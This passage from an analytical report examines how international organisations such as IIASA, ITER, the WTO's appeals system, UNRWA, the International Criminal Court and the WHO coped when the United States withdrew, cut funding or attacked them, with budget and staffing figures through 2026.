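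Computing had changed so much in ten years that the centre soon needed another purpose. UIA's *Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics (IBI)*, an entry in a yearbook of international organisations, dates the centre's conversion into a policy bureau to 1969–1974.

The bureau described its new work in *The Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics (IBI)* (1985), a promotional account that lists activities but offers little evidence of results. In 1978 it and UNESCO held a conference on national computing policy in Spain, which more than 70 countries attended. In 1980 it held another in Rome on transborder data flow, the movement of machine-readable data across borders for processing, storage or use. It then surveyed how governments and multinational companies handled such data. It also trained officials, sent technical missions to poorer countries and paid for pilot projects. It argued that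 governments should control the computerisation of their countries and needed a supranational body in which to coordinate their policies.

Member governments approved and paid for the programme, but it is unclear how they divided the cost or what happened in the exit that preceded the bureau's end. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas list the bureau among the five organisations that ceased to exist after a powerful member left, but they do not name the member, date its departure or say what it paid. They define a powerful member broadly, so it may not have been a large contributor.

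The bureau closed in 1988, although Debre and Dijkstra counted its secretariat as large. One possible reason is competition from the Intergovernmental Informatics Programme, which was set up in November 1985 to strengthen cooperation "in the field of informatics for development" (UIA, *Intergovernmental Informatics Programme (IIP)*). Members who could get similar help there had less reason to keep paying for the bureau. But the timing is the only evidence for this explanation, and the new programme might equally have been a response to trouble at the bureau.

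Little is certain about how the members wound up the bureau or what became of its staff, its database and any debts. A chapter on the period, *"Going digital". A Historical Perspective on Early International Cooperation in Informatics* (2012), calls the bureau's history "little known". The bureau closed after a powerful member left, but it is unclear whether the lost money was the cause.

### A private academy takes the American seat

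Representatives of the United States, the Soviet Union and ten other countries signed the charter of the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) in London in October 1972. According to IIASA's own history, the signing followed six years of effort by President Lyndon Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin. Scientists from both sides of the Cold War worked there on shared civilian problems such as energy supply and pollution.

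The institute's members are scientific organisations, one for each country, not governments. The US National Academy of Sciences held the American seat at first, and the US government paid for it. After the government withdrew the money in 1983, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, a private learned society in Massachusetts, took over the seat and raised private funds to support it for about a decade, according to its *International Institute of Applied Systems Analysis*. The government resumed full funding in 1992. The National Academies, which include the National Academy of Sciences, took the seat back in 2003.

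Federal money had started to reach IIASA again before 1992, through the National Science Foundation (NSF). The NSF gave the American Academy a one-year award, apparently in 1987, towards IIASA projects on subjects such as population ageing and the effects of climate change. It made a similar award after the State Department confirmed in April 1990 that this was consistent with US foreign policy, according to the NSF's record of the award. So for part of the decade the government was paying for some of IIASA's research but not for the American membership. It could do so easily because an American organisation held the seat.

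In December 1989 President George H. W. Bush determined that IIASA was doing useful scientific work and merited American support, according to the National Science Foundation. Another of the foundation's award records includes the condition that IIASA should redirect its research towards American concerns, especially global environmental change. The American Academy's committee helped develop a ten-year plan, which IIASA's council adopted in June 1991. Full funding resumed the next year.

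This looks like another concession that brought a funder back, as at the ILO. But the Berlin Wall had fallen a month before the President's decision, and that alone may have made an institute linking East and West seem less risky or more useful. The government's motives in 1983 are hard to establish, so there is no way to tell whether the new plan answered its original complaint. The size of the American dues is equally uncertain, so it is impossible to say how large a gap the private donors filled.

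Running the American committee cost little. A National Science Foundation (1993) grant of $714,380 paid for its office, travel and student places for about three and a half years, or roughly $200,000 a year. (This did not include the membership dues.)

The American Academy could take over the US seat only because IIASA's seats belong to scientific organisations. At UNESCO or the ILO, a private society could have donated money but could not have taken over the US government's seat and vote. The case also differs from what leadership transition theory describes, because the replacement came from inside the departing country rather than from a rival power.

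Other members also had reasons to keep IIASA going. According to IIASA (2017), its analysis has been central to European air pollution policy since the 1980s, and its membership had grown to 24 countries, double the founding number. The institute is a biased judge of its own influence, but the growth in membership is a sign that others valued its work.

### ITER loses a partner and halves its cost

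A fusion reactor would produce energy by joining light atomic nuclei. The United States, Europe, Japan and the Soviet Union began to design one together, called ITER, in 1988. *Project Genesis and Evolution* (Spears, Casci and colleagues, 2026), a history published by ITER itself, reports that each partner wanted to be able to continue alone if the others dropped out. They therefore negotiated rights to the shared technology before signing the agreement for the detailed design in July 1992, by which time Russia had replaced the Soviet Union.

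The United States was not ITER's largest funder. Between 1992 and 2001, Europe and Japan each carried out about a third of the project's €660 million of research and development, and the United States and Russia about a sixth each. These figures include nearly three years after the United States left, so its share was somewhat higher while it was a partner. Even so, the US withdrawal was an easier test for ITER than for UNESCO or the ILO.

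The design finished in early 1998 would have cost $7.2 billion to build at 1997 prices, plus $1.2 billion for management and research during construction. Congress had already cut the American fusion budget, and oil was cheap. Some American scientists also doubted that the plasma would ignite, that is, stay hot without outside heating. In February 1998, the partners asked for cheaper options at the request of the United States. By July they had set a target of halving the direct cost.

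The United States left anyway, and in October 1998 the other three parties agreed in Yokohama to continue the design work until July 2001. The Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics notes that the United States stayed in ITER's technology projects until mid-1999, which is probably why some accounts, including Physics World's *US rejoins ITER negotiations* (2003), date the American exit to that year.

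The partners saved money mainly by giving up ignition as a requirement. The new goal was a plasma that produced at least ten times as much power as the heating systems put into it. This allowed a smaller machine, with the radius of the plasma ring reduced from 8.1 metres to 6.2 and the planned fusion power reduced by about two-thirds, to 500 megawatts. Spears and colleagues put the direct construction cost at just under half that of the 1998 design.

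The exit still caused disruption. The project closed its San Diego office and moved the non-American staff to its sites in Germany and Japan. The extension had a weak legal basis because one of the four parties to the original agreement had not signed the extension. In 1999 the remaining partners disagreed about what to build. Japan and Russia wanted to settle on a design, but Europe was still negotiating its research budget and pressed for deeper cuts. The director chose a design that October, eight months after the disagreement became public.

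The savings from building a smaller machine more than offset the loss of the American contribution. Under a plan from January 2000, the partners would share three-quarters of the capital cost equally, and the host would also pay the remaining quarter. Each non-host partner would therefore pay 18.75% of the cost with four partners and 25% with three. Because the smaller machine was half the price of the 1998 design, 25% of its cost equalled 12.5% of the cost of the larger one. If the same rule had applied to the 1998 design, each non-host partner would have paid a third less for the small machine without the Americans than for the large one with them.

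### Why the United States came back to ITER

The US energy secretary announced on 30 January 2003 that the United States would rejoin ITER. The American Institute of Physics's *Abraham Announces U.S. Will Rejoin ITER* (2003) attributes the 1998 exit to concerns about cost and project management. The redesign had addressed the concern about cost. Physics Today's *US plans to rejoin ITER collaboration* puts the estimated cost at $10 billion before the redesign and $5 billion after it, and reports that the administration thought the lower figure reasonable. The older estimate varies between sources, probably because they use different price years and include different items. The United States expected to pay about 10% of the $5 billion, or $500 million.

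In 1998 the partners could offer the United States only a target for a cheaper machine. By 2003 they had a complete design, and American cost experts had reviewed it in November 2002 and found its cost estimate credible. Finished reforms may have mattered more to the United States than promises, as they may have to Britain and Germany at UNIDO.

The United States had reasons to rejoin besides the cheaper design. Two American scientific committees had recommended it, as Physics Today reported, and the project was moving ahead without the country. The senior Republican and Democrat on the House Science Committee warned that the United States might "lose the chance to join as a partner", according to AIP. China entered the negotiations at the same time as the United States, and South Korea soon afterwards.

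The saving did not last. Seven partners signed the construction agreement in November 2006, and the American share of construction is about 9%, according to US ITER's *Project History*. By the end of 2023 the United States had contributed more than $2.9 billion, nearly six times what it had expected in 2003 (without adjusting for inflation), according to figures in the Congressional Research Service's *ITER*. Full operation has slipped to 2039. The United States kept paying through these overruns, although it had left in 1998 over a lower estimate. One difference is that Congress wrote American participation into law in 2005 and reaffirmed it in 2020.

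### Five points of comparison

| | The bureau | IIASA | ITER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payers | Member governments, in unknown shares | Scientific organisations, from 12 countries at the start | Four partners, then three |
| Host state | Italy, on unknown terms | Austria, on unknown terms | None at the time, but three partners promised to offer sites |
| Physical assets | A database, but no known large facility | Mainly models and studies | Test equipment and prototype parts, but no reactor |
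| Use of the output | Advice and training, with a similar programme available from 1985 | Energy studies and European air pollution policy | The next step in each partner's own fusion programme |
| Substitute member | None known | The American Academy | None until China and others joined in 2003 |

ITER probably benefited from having few payers. Three partners with large fusion programmes could each see that the project depended on them, as in Snidal's group argument. The bureau's larger membership may have made it easier for each government to let others pay, but this is a guess without figures for each member's share.

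A host state was neither necessary nor sufficient for survival. The bureau closed even though it had its headquarters in Rome. ITER had no site when the United States left, but it had three partners willing to bid for one, and it survived. Canada, which took part through Europe, made the first formal offer in June 2001, which allowed construction negotiations to begin. It withdrew the offer in December 2003, but by then France and Japan were competing to be the host.

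The survivors differ from the bureau more clearly in how much their members needed the work. In January 1999 an ITER working group concluded that the American alternative to a single large machine, which was to build several smaller facilities, would delay fusion by ten years or more and cost substantially more. The group had an interest in ITER, but its eight members from the American fusion programme agreed with the conclusion. There is no comparable evidence that governments would have struggled without the bureau.

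A substitute member clearly helped IIASA by filling the American seat until the US government was ready to pay again. ITER continued for more than four years without a substitute because it could make its planned machine smaller before construction began.

That option no longer exists, because the partners now supply most of ITER's components themselves instead of paying cash into a common fund. If a partner left during construction, the others could lose parts of the reactor as well as money, and would have to find someone else able to make those parts.

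## Studies of organisations under a hostile campaign

A government can damage an international organisation without leaving it, and even without ever having joined it. Hirschmann's *To be or not to be?* lists five ways states damage organisations: they cut the budget, block appointments, narrow the mandate, break central rules or withdraw. Heinkelmann-Wild describes a newer tactic in *As US disengagement puts global institutions to the test*, a 2025 interview published by his university, LMU. The United States now asks for recorded votes on UN resolutions that members used to adopt by consensus, such as those on sustainability and women's rights. He thinks this erodes shared values and makes it harder for the EU to speak with one voice.

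Other members can repair some of this damage by replacing the missing dues, but extra funding doesn't help when one member blocks the appointment of a judge.

### Forty-one attacks

In *(De-)Coding “America First”*, Heinkelmann-Wild counted 41 attacks by the first Trump administration on 24 international institutions. He found that the attacks escalated where the United States lacked influence, and that the institutions were largely resilient. *Trump’s defiance of international institutions*, his summary of the results on the International Affairs blog, reports that only a minority of the institutions seriously declined or collapsed.

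This looks better than his record of 110 cases of ended American support, in which 56% of institutions decayed. But some of the 41 attacks went no further than criticism and demands for reform, which leave an institution little to recover from. The 24 institutions are therefore weaker evidence than the 110 cases about the effects of losing the largest funder.

### Blocking power

Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Kruck (2024), in *How negative institutional power moderates contestation*, explain the escalation by a state's negative institutional power, or blocking power. This is its ability to avoid outcomes it dislikes, either by stopping a decision from inside, for example with a veto, or by leaving to escape the effects. They argue that the less a state can do either, the more radically it attacks the organisation.

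| Position of the dissatisfied state | Expected attack | Example from 2017–2021 |
|---|---|---|
| It can shape decisions | Criticism and demands | World Bank |
| It can only block decisions | Obstruction from inside | World Trade Organization (WTO) |
| It can do neither, but leaving frees it from the decisions | Exit | Paris Agreement on climate change |
| It can do neither, and leaving does not free it | An attempt to bring the institution down | Nuclear deal with Iran |

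*Decoding “America First”* (2025), a post by the same three political scientists on the academic blog Duck of Minerva, gives more detail. Trump stopped criticising the World Bank after its president introduced a fund for women entrepreneurs that won over Trump's daughter Ivanka. At the International Monetary Fund, the United States can block any major proposal alone, because these need 85% of the votes and it has more than 15%. At the UN Human Rights Council, it could not stop majorities from condemning Israel, and it left.

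The evidence for the theory is the four cases in the table and eight shorter ones about other dissatisfied powers. The researchers chose these cases themselves and claim only that the cases make the theory plausible. A forecast is a better test, and they published one in January 2025, two days after Trump returned to office. They expected him to only criticise the IMF, the World Bank and NATO, but to obstruct the WTO from inside. They thought he might abandon the UN climate convention, the Human Rights Council, UNRWA and the UN Population Fund.

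Within a year he had turned against all four. But his first administration had already left or stopped funding three of them, so anyone expecting a repeat would have predicted those three. Only the climate convention was a new target. Heinkelmann-Wild (2026), in *The West Must Act Decisively*, sees the same pattern in the latest withdrawals. Romero and Patrick (June 2026), in *Retreat, Rebel, Replace, or Reform?*, found that the second administration's record was mixed across institutions. That is consistent with selective attacks, but it doesn't show that blocking power explains which institutions were attacked.

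The United States abandoned both UNRWA and the World Health Organization, although both depended heavily on American money. This fits badly with the part of the theory in which such dependence gives a state influence and so should make it less likely to leave. Voting rules seem to predict American behaviour better than money does, so an organisation can't count on its financial dependence to keep its funder.

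The Loop's *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations* suggests giving the United States and other major powers special vetoes, for instance in the Human Rights Council. It finds that veto rights have helped dissatisfied states to stay. However, Heinkelmann-Wild told his university that vetoes let a single state obstruct a whole organisation, so they may only replace the risk of exit with the risk of paralysis.

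### What secretariats did to survive

*Donald Trump and the survival strategies of international organisations* (Dijkstra, von Allwörden and colleagues, 2022) uses 67 interviews to compare how officials responded at NATO, the WTO and the UN climate convention. It distinguishes between giving way and resisting, and between what officials say and what they do. Officials can combine these, for example by agreeing with a critic in public but changing nothing.

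NATO officials publicly used Trump's complaints to press the allies to spend more on defence, while quietly shielding the alliance from his position on Russia. Officials at the climate convention thought the American exit from the Paris Agreement was inevitable, so they worked with groups outside government to keep other countries from following. WTO officials had no strategy and did little to save their appeals court.

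Dijkstra and colleagues attribute the differences to four conditions: strong leadership, a centralised staff, formal powers such as setting the agenda, and allies outside the organisation. They infer cause by comparing which conditions were present in each of the three cases. Four conditions, each present or absent, make 16 combinations, and three organisations can show at most three, so the study can't show which condition mattered most. It also explains how officials responded, not whether their response saved the organisation.

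A later book by Dijkstra and co-authors, *The Survival of International Organizations*, extends the comparison to six cases and draws on more than 100 interviews. It again stresses leadership, structure and outside networks.

Hirschmann's *International organizations' responses to member state contestation* (2021) compares three periods in which member states put pressure on the UN Population Fund. She argues that the staff's own actions largely shaped the fund's response, which could range from inertia to building resilience. In *How international organizations can resist political shocks* (Duck of Minerva, 2022), she recommends that staff build coalitions before the next attack and raise funds more professionally. Staff usually need members' consent to change the dues, but an organisation that already receives many voluntary contributions can look for more, including from private donors.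 This advice would help a trade court much less than a body whose work the public wants to support.

In *Second Attempt at America First*, Dijkstra (2026) expects many organisations to shrink and some to merge under the second Trump administration, although several leaders have begun planning how to protect their organisations.

### Did Stoltenberg save NATO?

Schuette (2021) makes the boldest claim for an official's influence, arguing in *6+1 Questions* that NATO would not have survived Trump's first term without its Secretary General, Jens Stoltenberg. According to Schuette, Trump was about to announce an American withdrawal at the 2018 summit. Congress would have prevented a formal exit, but Schuette thinks the announcement alone would have done irreparable damage.

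Stoltenberg managed the summit so that Trump could leave with a victory. He sided with Trump against other allies over their military spending and gave Trump more credit than he deserved for the rise in that spending. He also used his bureaucratic powers to protect the stronger defences that NATO had built after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014.

Schuette interviewed 23 senior officials in Washington and Brussels, some of whom were present for key decisions. He is one of Dijkstra's co-authors, and his study came out of the same research project, so the two sets of interviews may overlap. They should not count as independent confirmations that NATO's officials mattered.

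Officials may overrate their own part. People who attended a tense summit remember what they and their colleagues did there, and have less reason to mention that a president might have backed down anyway. NATO's survival makes this problem worse, because the same officials might have blamed forces beyond their control if the alliance had collapsed.

Schuette's sources reduce this problem but don't remove it. He interviewed officials from both the Trump and Stoltenberg camps, and the Americans had little reason to flatter the Secretary General, though some may have had reason to exaggerate how close Trump came to leaving NATO, since that made their own role in restraining him look more important. He did not interview Stoltenberg, so the account doesn't rest on Stoltenberg's own version of events. The WTO findings also count against the objection, because interviewees there described officials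 who failed to act.

A harder problem is that no witness can know what would have happened without Stoltenberg. Schuette acknowledges in *Why NATO survived Trump* (2021) that other explanations have some value, including the American foreign policy establishment and Trump's own personality. The theory of blocking power offers another. It predicts that the United States, because it dominates NATO, would make threats, win concessions and stay, whoever was Secretary General. If Trump really was about to announce an exit in 2018, that prediction nearly failed in one of the theory's main cases. The interviews are stronger evidence that Stoltenberg handled the crisis skilfully than that nobody else could have done so.

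### Blocking the judges

The WTO's appeals court, the Appellate Body, normally has seven members who serve four-year terms, and three of them hear each appeal. Every WTO member has to accept each appointment, so a single government can block it.

The United States began obstructing appointments to the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body in 2016, under President Obama, and the first Trump administration blocked all of them. As members' terms ended, their seats stayed empty, and in December 2019 the body fell below the three members it needs to hear an appeal.

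Lower panels at the WTO still hear disputes, but a government that loses can appeal to the Appellate Body, which has no judges. Under WTO rules, the panel's decision cannot take effect until the appeal is over, so the loser can delay it indefinitely. The United States faces no penalty for its blockade on appointing judges and keeps all its rights as a member. President Biden kept the blockade in place. *Bound to Retreat?* (Heinkelmann-Wild and Schütte, 2025) traces the American retreat from such institutions to causes that predate Trump, including the rise of China and the loss of American control.

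In 2020 the EU, China and other WTO members set up a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. WTO rules already let two governments settle a dispute by arbitration. Participants promise in advance to use arbitration for appeals, and they choose the arbitrators from a pool that the United States cannot block. Japan joined in 2023 and Britain in 2025. The arbitrators have ruled on EU challenges to Colombian duties on frozen chips and to Chinese court orders in patent cases.

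The arrangement covers a dispute only when both governments belong to it, so it covers none that involve the United States. If participants made up half of the governments that bring cases and half of those that defend them, and the two sides met at random, it would cover only a quarter of disputes.

The WTO case fits leadership transition theory better than the argument about secretariats, because the EU organised the substitute for the Appellate Body while WTO officials did little. The new arrangement restored appeals for the governments that wanted them, but it did not bring back the Appellate Body.

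The blockade was still in place in December 2025, when Heinkelmann-Wild told LMU that the United States was using bilateral deals to build its own trade system. He and his co-authors had proposed a compromise that would let a government block a ruling it considers contrary to its national interest, instead of blocking the whole court. The trade system before 1995 worked in much the same way. The compromise might keep the United States involved, but governments would have the strongest incentive to use the veto in the cases where a binding ruling matters most.

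### When other donors stop too

UNRWA depends almost entirely on voluntary contributions. It has no membership of its own for a government to leave, so a hostile donor stops paying and withdraws from its advisory and supervisory work.

If even a fairly small number of donors follow the largest one out, the extra money needed from each of those who stay can roughly double. Suppose the largest donor provides 30% of an agency's income and leaves. The others have to give 43% more to replace it. If donors who provide a quarter of the remaining money also leave, the agency has lost 47.5% of its income, and those who stay must give 90% more.

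It is hard to show that other donors were following the United States when they suspended payments to UNRWA. When the United States stopped paying the agency in 2018, other donors at first gave more. Several European governments suspended payments in 2019, but they did so after allegations of misconduct by the agency's managers. In January 2024 Israel accused 12 UNRWA employees of taking part in the Hamas attack of October 2023. The United States suspended its funding, and others did the same within days. In all, 16 donors held back about $450 million.

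Each wave of suspensions followed an accusation against UNRWA that every donor could read for itself. The American decision may have made it easier for other donors to suspend payments, but they might have done so anyway. Most of them resumed payments within months, after UNRWA dismissed staff and an independent review recommended reforms, even though the United States did not. This suggests that they were not only following Washington.

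The second Trump administration barred funding for UNRWA in February 2025, but this time other donors did not rush to follow. Sweden had already decided to end its core support, but it cited an Israeli law against the agency's operations. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted by a large majority to extend UNRWA's mandate to June 2029. The vote brought in no money and could not protect the agency's buildings. In January 2026 Israeli crews began demolishing parts of its compound in East Jerusalem.

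Elsewhere, political support has also become a less reliable sign of funding. Heinkelmann-Wild told LMU that European governments still praise multilateral institutions but do less for them than they did in Trump's first term. He attributes this to stronger right-wing populist parties, the effects of the pandemic and the cost of defence against Russia. European governments also fear provoking the United States, which guarantees their security.

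### Sanctions on a court that others pay for

The International Criminal Court in The Hague tries individuals for war crimes and similar offences. Japan pays the largest share of its members' dues. The United States has never joined, so it can't threaten the court by withholding contributions.

The theory of blocking power suggests why the United States attacked the court by other means. The United States is not a member, so it has no vote to use and no membership to give up, but the court can still charge Americans with crimes committed on a member's territory. The United States therefore belongs in the last row of the table, which covers states that try to bring an institution down.

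The first Trump administration imposed sanctions on the International Criminal Court's prosecutor in 2020, and Biden lifted them the next year. Trump issued a new order in February 2025, after the court had approved an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. By the end of that year the United States had sanctioned eight judges and three prosecutors, though not the court itself.

Such an order freezes a person's assets in the United States and forbids Americans to provide that person with money, goods or services. An American software firm then has to decide whether serving the prosecutor's office counts as serving the prosecutor. A European bank may be free under its own country's law to keep a judge's account, but may close it to protect the bank's access to the dollar system. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the court, has described losing accounts with American companies and having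 trouble with banks in Europe.

The prosecutor, Karim Khan, lost access to his Microsoft email in 2025, although Microsoft denied that it had stopped serving the court. Officials had prepared for worse by paying staff several months in advance. In October 2025 the court confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German-backed alternative. These steps are examples of what Hirschmann calls building resilience, and they address a weakness that would not show up in data on contributions.

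If the United States sanctioned the court as a whole, its members could keep paying their dues, but the court might struggle to find a bank willing to receive the money or pass it on to staff and suppliers. New software would not solve this problem.

The EU's blocking statute can forbid European companies to obey particular foreign sanctions. The EU used it in 2018, after the United States left the Iran nuclear deal, but most large European companies pulled out of Iran anyway because they had more to lose in the American market. The court's banks would face a similar choice, although holding an account for a court in The Hague is much less risky than investing in Iran.

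## Budget and staffing records of the WHO and the UN since 2025

The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN agency that tracks epidemics and advises health ministries, is the largest organisation the United States has left since 2025. It reports on its budget, staff and funding gaps several times a year, so its response is unusually easy to follow. The United States is still a member of the UN itself, but the UN has gone without much of the American funding.

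### Two notices to the WHO

President Trump first gave notice of withdrawal from the WHO in July 2020, to take effect a year later. President Biden cancelled the notice on his first day in office in January 2021. That month the WHO's Executive Board set up a working group on more reliable funding, according to the WHO. The threat of withdrawal may have contributed to the effort to reduce reliance on a few donors, but Anews' *WHO chief calls 2025 a year of stark contrasts* (2026) reports that the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, dates that effort to several years earlier.

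Trump again gave notice that the United States would leave the WHO in January 2025, on his first day back in office, and the exit took effect on 22 January 2026. The WHO's constitution has no exit clause. When the United States joined in 1948, it alone reserved the right to leave, provided it gave a year's notice and met its financial obligations in full for that fiscal year, according to The Straits Times' *WHO chief says turmoil following US exit creates chance for reset*. Free Malaysia Today's *WHO chief says turmoil creates chance for reset* reports that the United States gave the notice but did not pay its dues for 2024 or 2025, about $260 million in total.

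The condition mentions only one fiscal year, so read literally it may cover only about half of the $260 million. The rest would be an ordinary debt. The WHO has little means of collecting either part, because its usual penalty for unpaid dues is to suspend a member's vote, which does not matter to a government that has left.

Argentina has also given notice, and the Executive Board had both notifications on its agenda in February 2026. Argentina pays less than 1% of the dues, so its exit hardly affects the budget. But it reserved no right to leave, so if the other members accept its departure, any member could cite it as a precedent for leaving.

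### How large the budget cut was

The WHO's base budget pays for its standing work, while emergencies and polio eradication have separate budgets totalling about $2 billion for 2026–27. Before the American notice of withdrawal, the WHO had planned a base budget of $5.3 billion for those two years. In May 2025 its members approved $4.2 billion, which is 21% less according to *Programme budget 2026–2027* (2025), a WHO paper for its African region.

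The $5.3 billion was only a plan. The base budget for 2024–25 was $4.97 billion, according to Devex's *What you need to know about WHO’s 2026-2027 budget proposal*, so the approved budget was about 15% smaller than the one before it. This is closer to what the WHO lost than the 21% figure, which compares the approved budget with the planned one.

The American exit explains only part of the cut to the WHO's base budget. For 2024–25 the United States owed about $260 million in dues and gave $154 million in voluntary contributions to the base budget, according to Health Policy Watch's *African nations ask WHO for increased funding*. These total about $414 million, but the base budget fell by about $770 million, even though other members had agreed to pay more in dues. Either the WHO expected other donors to give much less or it was budgeting more cautiously. WHO's *Audited financial statements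 2025* mention both reduced donor funding and unpaid dues.

In October 2026 Tedros said that the WHO's budget was 23% larger than when he took office in 2017, and that its reserves had doubled, according to Anews' *Eastern Mediterranean hardest hit by attacks on healthcare, funding cuts* (2026). Prices in the United States have risen by about a third since 2017, so the budget probably buys less than it did then.

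### A quarter of the staff

The WHO employed 9,401 people on 1 January 2025 and 8,569 at the end of that year. It expected to have 7,283 by 30 June 2026, a fall of 23% in 18 months, according to Health Policy Watch's *WHO Gender Parity Dips Amidst Staff Cuts, but Women Advance Slightly*. Devex's *WHO to lose nearly 2,400 jobs by mid-2026* reported an earlier forecast of 2,371 departures, 1,282 of them dismissals.

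Health Policy Watch's *WHO cutting up to 28% of staff by June 2026* points out that these figures leave out consultants and others on temporary contracts, of whom the WHO engaged more than 8,000 in 2024. This group shrank by 23% during 2025, from the equivalent of 7,582 full-time posts to 5,844, while the regular staff shrank by 9.4%. Together, the two groups shrank by about 15%, so the official staff count understated the first year's losses.

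The WHO's cuts were deepest in senior management and at headquarters. It planned to reduce the number of its most senior directors by 42% and the combined staff of its Geneva headquarters and shared services by 29%. Country offices now have nearly 46% of the staff, a larger share than before.

After the United States withdrew from the ILO in 1977, the ILO cut its planned spending by a similar proportion to the WHO but abolished only about 4% of its posts. The two agencies spend their money differently, and the ILO had some reason to hope that the United States would soon return.

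The WHO eased the transition with its reserves, of which members let it use up to $410 million for severance pay and salary gaps. It expected to need only $206.2 million. About half of the departures were retirements, expired contracts and other exits that required no severance pay. But *WHO Member States Warn of Acute Operational Risks Amidst Severe Budget Cuts* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) reports that Raul Thomas, an assistant director-general, told members in May 2026 that people still expected the same results from a smaller workforce.

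### Raising the dues

Members' dues made up 16% of the WHO's budget in 2020–21. In 2022 members agreed to raise them in steps to half of the base budget by 2030–31. In May 2025 they approved a 20% increase, worth about $180 million over two years (Chakamba, 2025, *WHO secures 60% of base budget for the next two years*).

The remaining members did not take over the American share. A WHO paper from early 2025 calculated their dues by a "78% model", which appears to charge them what they would have owed if the United States were still paying its 22%. Health Policy Watch's *China’s 2026 WHO Fee Could Match US Levels Today* gives total dues for 2026 as $537.4 million without the United States and $692.9 million with it. The first figure is 78% of the second, which fits this reading. If members had also covered the American share, their dues would have risen by about 54% instead of 20% (1.20 ÷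 0.78 = 1.54).

At $537.4 million a year, dues to the WHO come to about $1.07 billion over two years, or 26% of its $4.2 billion base budget. They would have covered 20% of the original $5.3 billion budget, so the WHO has moved closer to its target for the share covered by dues partly by cutting its budget.

Members would have to roughly double their dues to pay for half of a $4.2 billion budget. They could do this by 2030–31 with two more increases of about 40% each, twice the size of the last one. They are due to decide on the next increase in May 2027.

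By May 2026 the WHO had collected only about 70% of its dues, and more than $184 million for 2025 was still unpaid. American dues probably account for around $130 million of that, which would leave the other members owing about $54 million, roughly a tenth of their bills. The collection rate should therefore improve now that the WHO no longer bills the United States.

### China pays its share

China now pays the largest dues of any WHO member. As at UNESCO, its share rose under the formula that sets dues rather than voluntarily. Its dues for 2026 are close to what the United States used to pay. China had resisted the planned increase before the vote in May 2025.

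China has been less generous with voluntary contributions. According to Romero and Patrick, it pledged $500 million over five years, or $100 million a year, compared with about $2.5 million a year before. But The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026) reports that China's voluntary giving was still low in 2025.

American voluntary contributions for 2024–25 came to $389 million, or about $195 million a year. Of the $389 million, $235 million was for emergencies. If China pays its whole pledge on top of its dues, it will replace about half of the annual American amount. Until it does, its pledge is only weak evidence for leadership transition theory.

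Other rich members are cutting back too. The German government's draft budget for 2027 reduces spending on global health and crisis preparedness, although its WHO dues rise slightly, according to *Germany Plans More Cuts To Global Health Funding, But Policymakers Push Back* (Sassmannshausen, 2026). Parliament may still change the draft.

### "No second wave"

On 2 September 2026, Tedros told reporters that the WHO was not in crisis and that there would be no second wave of budget cuts, according to the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti. The funding record partly supports him. The gaps in the table are approximate and assume a base budget of $4.2 billion.

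| Date of the WHO's statement | Share of the 2026–27 base budget funded | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 60% | $1.6 billion |
| February 2026 | 85% | $630 million |
| May 2026 | 90% | $420 million |
| October 2026 | 95% | $210 million |

At least some of these shares include money the WHO expected but had not yet received. For example, the May 2026 figure was a projection, according to Premium Times' *WHO says finances stabilised after restructuring, funding shocks*. The shares are also higher because the budget was cut. The money that covers 95% of the $4.2 billion budget would cover only 75% of the original $5.3 billion.

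Under its 2024–2025 budget, the WHO could not pay for all its existing posts and had to hold down spending, even though its base budget was 96% funded at the end of March 2025, including projections, according to its report *Financing and implementation of the Programme budget 2024–2025* (2025). Members were paying their dues more slowly, and the WHO depended more on tightly earmarked contributions, which it could not move to programmes that were short of money.

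Suppose an agency runs ten programmes that cost $10 million each. Donors fully fund nine but give only $5 million for the tenth. The agency is 95% funded, but one programme has lost half its money, and the agency may have to dismiss that programme's staff.

Tedros's claim is therefore plausible for the total budget until the end of 2027, but particular programmes could still lose more jobs. He cannot promise much about later budgets, because he leaves office in August 2027.

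### The programmes that ran short

In February 2026 Tedros named five areas in which earmarking had left "pockets of poverty": emergency preparedness, drug-resistant infections, health financing, resilience to climate change and the social causes of ill health. He still spoke of such pockets in October, when the budget was 95% funded. Much of this work is preventive and produces few results that a single donor could claim, which may be why donors neglect it.

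In May 2026, the WHO was short another $553 million for emergency work outside its base budget. Its contingency fund, which pays for the first response to an outbreak, held less than $20 million against a target of $100 million. Maria Van Kerkhove, the acting head of its epidemics department, called this level "dangerously low". An independent oversight committee compared the cuts with those after the 2008 financial crisis, when the WHO also reduced its emergency teams.

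The WHO's office for the Eastern Mediterranean expected voluntary contributions to fall by 27% for base work and 50% for emergencies, according to the WHO presentation *Programme budget 2026–2027*. It listed disease surveillance, laboratories, outbreak response and help for refugees among the areas at risk.

An approved budget is a ceiling on spending, so it can hide a loss of funding. In May 2025, when delegates from poorer regions complained about cuts, WHO officials replied that most regional offices had budgets larger than the money they had to spend. A programme can therefore keep its full allocation on paper while doing much less.

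### Cuts and arrears at the UN

By spring 2026 the United States owed the UN about $4 billion for the regular budget and peacekeeping, according to Romero and Patrick. It had paid about $160 million in February, or 4% of the debt. In April it made further payments conditional on nine "quick-win" reforms, including a smaller staff, changes to pensions and an end to business-class travel for most officials.

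Secretary-General António Guterres warned that the UN could face financial collapse as early as July. The UN was still operating in September, after a change to its rule on unspent money and a partial American payment. Despite that payment, new bills left the American debt slightly larger than in the spring.

Guterres launched a reform programme called UN80 in March 2025, the year of the UN's 80th anniversary. The American ambassador, Mike Waltz, told Congress in March 2026 that the UN had cut its regular budget by 15%, or about $570 million, and eliminated nearly 3,000 headquarters posts. His budget figures imply a fall from $3.8 billion to about $3.2 billion, but members approved $3.45 billion for 2026, a cut of about 9% from $3.8 billion. Waltz may have been describing the Secretary-General's proposal instead.

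When a member withholds its dues, an organisation has to spend less than its official budget and keep billing members for the full amount to break even, as UNESCO did after 2011. Cutting the official budget leaves a shortfall because it lowers every member's bill. Suppose an organisation has a budget of $100 million, and a member that owes 22% pays nothing. The organisation collects $78 million. If it then cuts its official budget to $78 million, it collects only about $61 million.

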